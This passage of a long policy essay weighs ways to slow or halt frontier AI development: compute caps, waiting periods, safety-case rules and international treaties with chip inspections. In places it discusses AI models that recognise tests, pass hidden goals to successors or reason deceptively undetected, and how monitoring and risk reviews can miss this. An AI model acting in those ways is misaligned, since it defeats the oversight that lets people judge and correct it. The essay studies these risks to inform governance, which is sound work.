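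A company that delays release without limiting internal use also widens the gap between its AI and everyone else's. The Institute for Progress lists such a gap as a possible source of concentrated power, because the company could gain large advantages in cyber operations or persuasion.

### Capping computing power for research

Of the measures with published estimates, a cap on computing power would delay development the most. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they recommend that governments use the year to set up a more lasting policy.

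Companies would regularly disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. The cap reduces the share for capabilities research to 19% and raises the share for serving customers to 51%. Safeguards and safety research also get more. The company's capabilities research slows, but it can sell much more use of its existing models.

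A company could try to get around the cap by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its models and then buying the data back. It could also train new models on its conversations with customers. The AI Futures Project would ban both. Auditors would need extensive access inside the company, and the project thinks whistleblowers could help if the penalties were harsh enough.

A harder problem is preventing a company from calling capabilities research safety research, since much real work is a mixture of the two. The project proposes setting aside up to 25% of computing power for research whose code and results companies must publish, with a few exceptions. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would pay for all of the work and share the benefits with every competitor. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing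 them, which would make the experiments less relevant to their real models. The project would start at about 5% and adjust the rules before raising the share.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (June 2026) proposes a cap on research computing and a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax is for harms that grow more gradually. A separate limit on individual training runs would make evasion harder.

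### How much research depends on chips

Estimates of what a cap on computing power would achieve depend on how much progress comes from chips and how much from ideas that need few chips to test. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of task that AI can complete. That length now doubles every seven months. It would instead double every 14, so a 16-fold increase would take 56 months rather than 28. The model assumes that runaway improvement from software alone cannot happen, though preventing it is one of the main things a cap would need to do.

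Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is more pessimistic about caps. He listed 36 advances used in the pretraining of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and used the original papers to estimate the computing power needed to develop each. About half would have been possible with only eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, or with no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed negligible computation, though some of these still needed many chips for a short time.

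This result is weaker evidence against Larsen and Dean's proposal than it first appears. Barnett asked whether researchers could have made each advance under a cap, not how long it would have taken them. His figures leave out failed experiments and large-scale tests, which could have used far more computing power. The computing power reported for a typical advance has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, excluding advances that needed almost none.

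A large company limited to 15% of its chips would still have far more than eight, so it could make the same discoveries. But it would run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers at once, and have less computing power to train models with the new methods. Barnett's findings are a bigger problem for a cap meant to stop progress, or for one that leaves out small laboratories. He concludes that governments would need to combine caps with other measures, such as legal rules.

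Caps and waiting periods also slow research at different stages. A cap takes effect immediately, and most of the delay comes while models are still relatively weak. A waiting period has more effect once AI is doing much of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) of the AI Futures Project consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would ideally use both, but if one were much easier to get adopted, they would support that one.

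### How uncertain the estimates are

Lifland describes his figures for waiting periods as medians from wide distributions, and they depend on assumptions that reasonable people reject. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model that separates two skills. One is making a result from a small experiment work at large scale, which researchers can measure and AI can practise. The other is judging whether a measured improvement has value outside the test, which is harder to measure and so harder to train.

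If AI improves equally quickly at both skills, the variant's forecast date for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work is June 2027. If AI improves at the second skill only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Changing this assumption moves the date by 20 months, at least four times as much as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would.

Slower progress of this kind would also change how much each measure delays development. In the worked example, if research speed rose less from one model to the next, a waiting period would cause a shorter delay. The effect on the delay from a cap is less clear, because it depends on how much computing power the harder kind of research needs.

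The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the individual numbers. A longer wait delays development more than a shorter one, and slowing research as a whole delays it more than postponing one run, but the estimate of two months could be badly wrong. The forecasters want a longer slowdown than Amodei does, and low estimates for his measures support their case. However, they published a positive estimate for the 14-day wait and praised Amodei for proposing one, so there is no obvious sign that they dismissed his measures unfairly.

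### Compute caps or safety cases

A company could instead continue at full speed until a model reached a set level of capability, then stop unless it could show that going further was safe. Amodei favours such thresholds, which would block training or use unless safety and security had also improved. Lifland thinks caps on research computing are more promising.

In principle, safety-case rules make better use of a slowdown than caps do. Caps restrict harmless and dangerous research alike, while safety-case rules let a company move quickly when the danger is low and require it to stop when the danger is high. Researchers would then spend more of the extra time with capable models, which can help them with alignment. Suppose a company catches a model trying to pass its hidden goals to its successor. A cap would let the company keep using the model more slowly, but a safety-case rule should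 require the company to withdraw it until the problem is fixed. The rule would also reward companies for expensive precautions, such as close monitoring or designs that keep a model's reasoning readable.

The difficulty with safety-case rules is that someone has to estimate the risk. In August, the AI Futures Project gave an example in which AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of takeover, and good safety-case rules reduce it to about 40%. With three leading companies, each could run a risk of about 1% a month. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

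Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 17 months would create a combined risk of about 40%. If assessors had underestimated the monthly risk by a factor of three, the combined risk would be 79%, slightly worse than the full-speed case. Nobody can currently estimate these risks to within a factor of three. When models such as Astra can recognise a test, a safety case that relies on good test results could be wrong by much more.

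Companies would also press assessors for favourable answers, and a government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked. Chip counts are easier to verify and apply to everyone equally. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a law could specify risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. He also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their embedded evaluators the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets.

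In August, the AI Futures Project thought well-run safety-case rules would be the ideal system but would need more preparation. By December, it was arguing that such rules are "not the right way to pace right now". These positions are compatible and suggest starting with a cap while assessors learn how to judge safety cases. Amodei could reply that a fixed-percentage cap might slow useful work for years without making any particular model safer. The best evidence for his view would be a record of outside assessors correctly predicting which models would cause trouble.

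### Who could impose a limit

The AI Futures Project says the US government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. One reader of the proposal replied that no existing law mentions limits on training or on using chips for research. The reader added that using emergency economic powers would probably fail in court, and that a new law would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, including after the 11 September 2001 attacks. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June needed no new law, but a general cap on research would be a much larger step.

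Access for auditors is another weak point. Readers observed that companies now grant it voluntarily and can withdraw it when the findings would restrict their training. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter banks, and any cap, waiting period or safety-case rule would probably need to give AI auditors a similar right.

### Preparing thresholds before using them

The Institute for Progress proposes a conditional slowdown. Officials would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and at what level. If a company passed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff away from that research. The company could use them instead to make models safer, help society withstand attacks, or spread the benefits of existing AI, for example by serving more customers or developing scientific applications.

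Under this system, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The report's 23 recommendations mostly prepare for a decision instead of making one. For example, it recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines for managing rapid improvement. It also recommends building a data centre designed to let outsiders verify what its chips are doing. Most of these steps would be useful even if automated research turned out to be fairly safe.

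The institute published its report in August, when Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress. METR's November finding strengthens the case for preparation. The approach also offers a compromise in the dispute over caps and safety cases, because evidence of danger would trigger the slowdown and companies would respond by moving chips. In their summary, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the institute say they are still unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the risk of bad regulation.

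Its main weakness is timing. The institute has not yet set the thresholds, so nobody can estimate how much delay they would produce. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached a milestone, it may already have passed more dangerous ones.

### The gains beside the time people want

By Lifland's estimates, neither Amodei's proposed waiting period nor Anthropic's own delays would provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. A 15% cap might provide one year.

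The AI Futures Project wants to gain many years, which is harder. It expects the United States to gain at most about a year by slowing down alone, because it estimates that China would catch up in roughly that time if American development stopped. Gaining more time would therefore require an international agreement.

The table uses ten years to illustrate "many years". For the waiting periods, it gives the longer of Lifland's two estimates, the delay to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The last column applies each delay to the 20-year research programme from the earlier example, with AI speeding up both safety research and the dangerous system's arrival fivefold.

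| Measure | Estimated delay | Share of Amodei's one to two years | Share of ten years | Chance that the research finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying public release | None directly | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | Under 1% | Under 0.1% | 20% |
| 14-day waiting period | About 4 weeks | 4–8% | Under 1% | 21% |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | 15–42% | 3–4% | 24–26% |
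| 15% cap on research computing | About 1 year | 50–100% | 10% | 33% |
| Safety-case or risk thresholds | No estimate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The time Amodei wants | 1–2 years | 100% | 10–20% | 33–43% |
| Ten years, as an example of "many years" | 10 years | 5–10 times as long | 100% | 86% |

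## Halting development until safety is established

Even a ten-year slowdown leaves researchers with a deadline. In the formula, the chance that safety research finishes first approaches 100% only if the delay has no limit, which means stopping development until the research is done. This assumes that a solution exists, that the halt lasts as long as the research takes, and that somebody can tell when the research has succeeded.

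### Five proposals

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, available on the book's website, calls itself an illustrative example and acknowledges that its writers are not policymakers.

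The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence but does not explain how to enforce it. A month after its publication, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop large training runs and research towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

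AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a less strict plan, called Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries ban rapid progress driven by automated AI research, and frontier training centres publish their methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident in their systems without worrying that the other is racing ahead.

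Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

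| Proposal | What would stop | Who would enforce it | How long it would last | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book and its draft treaty | Work towards superintelligence, everywhere | An international agency with inspectors | No fixed date | Far better methods and understanding |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | No fixed date | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |
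| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Possibly decades | A record of success in alignment, agreement on methods, and controls on misuse |
| Plan A | Rapid progress driven by automated AI research | The United States and China | Until about 2040 | Both countries' confidence in their systems |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily | A US federal agency | The ban is permanent; the pause has no fixed date | For the pause, working rules and model reviews; for the ban, nothing |

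Only the book, the statement and MIRI's draft propose a halt that lasts until researchers establish safety. Plan A is a long slowdown with a target date. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A's researchers think people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it. The bill's pause could end before alignment is solved, because a regulator can write rules and review models without knowing how to align superintelligence.

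The bill also defines superintelligence unusually broadly, to include any system that matches human performance across a wide range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That threshold is well below AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything, and some people would say today's models already meet it. MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely test for that, the draft treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build it.

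The proposals also differ in where they would apply. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The bill would bind only the United States, though it would direct the government to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

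### What inspectors would have to count

MIRI's team would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which inspectors can estimate from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. It bans runs above 10^24 operations, a third of the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

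Inspectors would start with the chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility and register the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction, so nobody could hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

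Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. This is practical because only a few companies make the key parts. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures about 90% of the main processors, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. China's growing domestic industry makes tracking harder, and the draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

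Inspectors who knew where the chips were would still have to find out what they were being used for, because running an existing model for customers would be legal and training a new one might not be. They could use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The MIRI draft also allows for remote deactivation, which *Article VII* of the version on the book's website does not mention.

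Chips that report their own use would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think secure versions are two to five years away. Until then, they want inspectors on site. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

For a medium-sized training run, the developer would submit its code, data and an estimate of the operations needed. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an agreed list.

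Research is the hardest thing to inspect, because ideas have no serial numbers or power use to track. The draft relies on interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers, and assumes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. That assumption has become less reliable since November 2025. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026, and the draft permits running existing models, so a government that wanted to cheat might need fewer experts and more chips. MIRI's team had warned that once someone trained an AI that could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them, which would require more invasive measures.

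### How cheating would show

A hidden data centre might show up in satellite images, electricity records or chip sales that do not match the register. A disguised training run could produce the wrong pattern of network traffic, or inspectors could repeat the declared work and get a different result. Secret research might show up when an approved run uses a method that is not on the list, or when well-known researchers stop publishing and cannot explain their current work.

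A small hidden cluster is harder to find but takes longer to do anything dangerous. The table shows the draft's judgements about how easily each cluster could be detected, and how long each would need for a training run at the 10^24 limit and for one 100 times as large. The times rest on the draft's fairly optimistic assumptions about how efficiently the chips would work.

| Cluster, in H100 chips | How hard it is to find | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
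|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Legal without monitoring | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Probably difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cluster becomes dangerous at around 1,000 chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, one that size would cost roughly $31 million, which many governments could afford. Inspectors would have about three years to find it if training a dangerous model took 10^26 operations, but less than two weeks if it took 10^24.

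### How better algorithms weaken the limit

A limit on computing operations weakens as researchers learn to get more from each one. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year.

Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^26 operations to train today, 100 times the limit, and that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. Training the model would fit under the limit after 4.2 years. After 8.4 years it would take only 10^22 operations, which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in about a week. The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take three years to train the model if it started now, but only about six weeks if it started three years from now.

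Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but they would also have to shrink the cluster that people may own without monitoring. If efficiency tripled every year, a single H100 could do the work of 16 today after two and a half years. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous too. MIRI's team doubts anyone could monitor those and thinks it would be wrong to try. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

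| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until the dangerous model fits under the limit | Time until one chip does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 7 years |
| 1.15 times | 33 years | 20 years |

The last row shows that the research ban would have to hold efficiency gains to roughly 15% a year, compared with 200% now, to keep the 16-chip rule working for a 20-year research programme. Barnett found that eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the advances he studied. Anyone could legally own twice that many, which suggests that it would be difficult to hold gains that low.

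The top row shows what would happen if efficiency improved at twice the historical pace, in line with METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent progress. Some of that progress may come from extra computing power, so the efficiency gain could be smaller. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. One estimate credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold efficiency gain. Another gain of that size would cut the 4.2 years in the example to 2.4.

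At a threefold yearly gain, a model trained at the draft's limit in December 2026 would match one that needed more than 4 × 10^24 operations in August 2025, so the limit would already allow a better model than DeepSeek-V3. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still judged in a conference version published in July that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". That now seems doubtful without lower limits and some control over the use of AI for research.

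### Who decides that the research is finished

The statement does not name anyone to decide whether a scientific consensus exists. In MIRI's draft, lasting changes to the limits need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could keep the halt going. The drafters suggest conditions for lifting it but leave the details open: an alignment field with a record of solving problems over several years, established agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project.

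The record of success would be hard to obtain during the halt. Researchers would build it mostly on models below the limit, so Irving's doubts about whether good behaviour carries over to much more capable systems would fully apply. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, which could include larger training runs. Plan A would let people study much stronger systems, but it would also bring the dangers of having them.

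Restarting development in steps could provide better evidence. Researchers would state in advance how their methods should work on a slightly larger model, outsiders would check the prediction, and regulators would raise the limit only if it was right. Going from 10^24 to 10^27 operations in threefold steps would take about seven such tests. If a prediction failed, everyone would return to the previous limit. This would catch methods that fail gradually, but it would not help much if a method first failed on a system that people could no longer switch off.

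Whoever judges whether the problem is solved could restart development too early or refuse to restart it after a solution is found. The 20-year research programme has about a 3.5% chance of success each year. If a panel always recognises a real solution but also has a 2% chance each year of accepting a wrong one, the chance that it restarts development too early is 2/(2 + 3.5), or about 36%. With a four-year programme, the same panel would restart too early only about 10% of the time, because it would have fewer chances to make the mistake. To keep the risk at 1% over the longer programme, the panel could accept a wrong solution only about once in 3,000 years.

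A stricter panel would approve fewer false solutions but reject more real ones. Only better tests would reduce both errors. If the panel had only a 5% chance each year of recognising a real solution, the halt would last an average of 20 years longer than necessary. If it demanded proof that nothing could go wrong, the halt would never end. How much harm the extra years would do depends on whose lives count, as in Bostrom's models.

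### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The closest thing to such a judgement today is an outside review of a company's claim that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low because, among other reasons, the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, unnoticed severe misalignment is very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

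Anthropic's argument that unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" illustrates the difficulty. The argument combines four pieces of evidence. Anthropic judges that two of them make such misalignment unlikely and the other two only somewhat unlikely. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such a combination is much weaker if the pieces share a mistaken assumption. Anthropic itself lists some possible mistakes of this kind. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

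Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

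A judgement that relies on limited capabilities cannot help decide when to end a halt, because the purpose of restarting is to build more capable models. In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of its limited capabilities, but warned that the model could be doing some kinds of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. In May 2026, METR (2026) looked at a different danger, automated research, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

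A review that might miss a higher risk gives little reassurance when it reports a low one. Suppose a judge thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the review reports low risk for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. A low-risk report should then raise the judge's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to only 54%. If just 5% of dangerous models got a low-risk report, it should rise to 95%. Nobody knows the real figures for Anthropic's methods, and a judge would need them before relying on the result.

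Three people wrote the October review using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. The company removed nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. A panel deciding whether to restart AI development worldwide would need far more access and could not give the developer a veto.

Some people at Anthropic also think the goal is distant. In *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Davis quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there, as saying that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to. The paper takes its title from an objective in the company's public benefit report.

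### Moratoria that ended on a condition

Biologists paused some DNA experiments in 1974. When they met at Asilomar, they agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged riskier. Those precautions included using weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The biologists kept a few experiments on hold because they considered them too dangerous. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as years passed without the kind of accident people had feared.

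The Asilomar scientists could restart their research once they had a rough ranking of the dangers and a way to contain each one, without first solving a foundational problem. AI researchers cannot yet rank future systems by danger with much confidence, and the Hugging Face attack began inside a test that was supposed to be isolated. Unlike bacteria, AI systems may also behave better when they notice they are being tested. A handful of public funders paid for much of the DNA research and could enforce the rules by withholding grants, whereas private companies pay for most frontier AI.

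A later pause is closer to the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after adopting a procedure for reviewing such experiments, although scientists still disagreed about whether the work was worth the risk. An AI pause that ends when a regulator is ready could likewise end without a consensus on safety. The earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), proposed in March, has a similar rule. It would stop the construction of new data centres until lawmakers enacted protections against AI's dangers.

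MIRI's team takes most of its precedents from arms control. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made countries scrap large warships, so governments have accepted limits below what they already had. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, as secret AI research would be. The team acknowledges that such precedents show an agreement is possible, not that its proposed agreement would work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but four more countries still acquired nuclear weapons. A treaty on superintelligence would fail if even one country developed it.

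### Whether countries would agree, and for how long

The most common objection to a halt is that the United States and China will not agree to one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and President Trump has said nothing since to suggest that this has changed. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support even a national ban would get. The drafters reply that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that governments can begin with openness and confidence-building measures before accepting strict limits. Abecassis compares the proposed coalition to past alliances between former enemies who faced an urgent common threat.

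That comparison is fair only if both governments see the threat. Earlier allies could usually see the army they were facing, but people who work on AI still disagree about how likely a takeover is. The staged approach is a stronger reply, because counting chips and testing ways to verify their use would also help with a cap or a shorter pause. Its drawback is that efficiency keeps improving and chips keep spreading while governments build trust.

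An agreement also has to last. The United States withdrew from two of the treaties that the drafters use as models, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, each after about 30 years. A halt of that length would give the 20-year research programme a 72% chance of finishing first, compared with 20% without a delay. The 72% figure assumes that nobody cheats successfully in the meantime and that research continues at its normal speed. The drafters admit that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. Under Plan A, each country would be able to destroy the computing power that the other has added since signing, which is meant to make breaking the deal less attractive.

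### The power that a halt would create

An organisation that can find every large cluster, question researchers and switch off data centres could abuse those powers. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States and China would start as the only members of the ruling council, each with a veto, so most of the world would live under rules it could not change. Countries outside the agreement would also have trouble obtaining AI chips.

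MIRI's team answers that racing is worse, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence first, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The team also notes that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict exports, and it suggests keeping the new powers narrow and their use transparent. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers the present race, but it is less convincing against a proposal that would slow the race with fewer powers. Plan A was designed partly with the concentration of power in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox that a slower and more open decade would help avoid concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands. Under the plan, several companies in different countries would reach similar levels of capability, which spreads power more widely but leaves more developers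 to watch.

### Whether a halt would ever end

Critics also fear that a halt would become permanent, and the ban on commercial whaling gives this fear some support. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling and planned to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists developed a method for setting safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994. But its members never agreed to use the method, partly because some opposed whaling however many whales there were. The ban is still in force. People who dislike AI for reasons unrelated to safety could likewise oppose a restart even after researchers had solved alignment.

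MIRI's team replies that an agreement able to last for decades could end sooner. They write that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should prepare for a long halt and can shorten it later. Shortening it would be easier if the council could lift the restrictions without a unanimous vote, though a majority vote would also make it easier to restart too early. Semafor reports that Kokotajlo answered critics of Plan A by saying his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and want people to survive to enjoy the benefits of AI. The plan's 2040 target supports him, but it also reintroduces a deadline, and alignment research may not be finished by then. The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence has no target date and no condition for lifting it, so only a new law could end it, even if there were strong evidence of safety.
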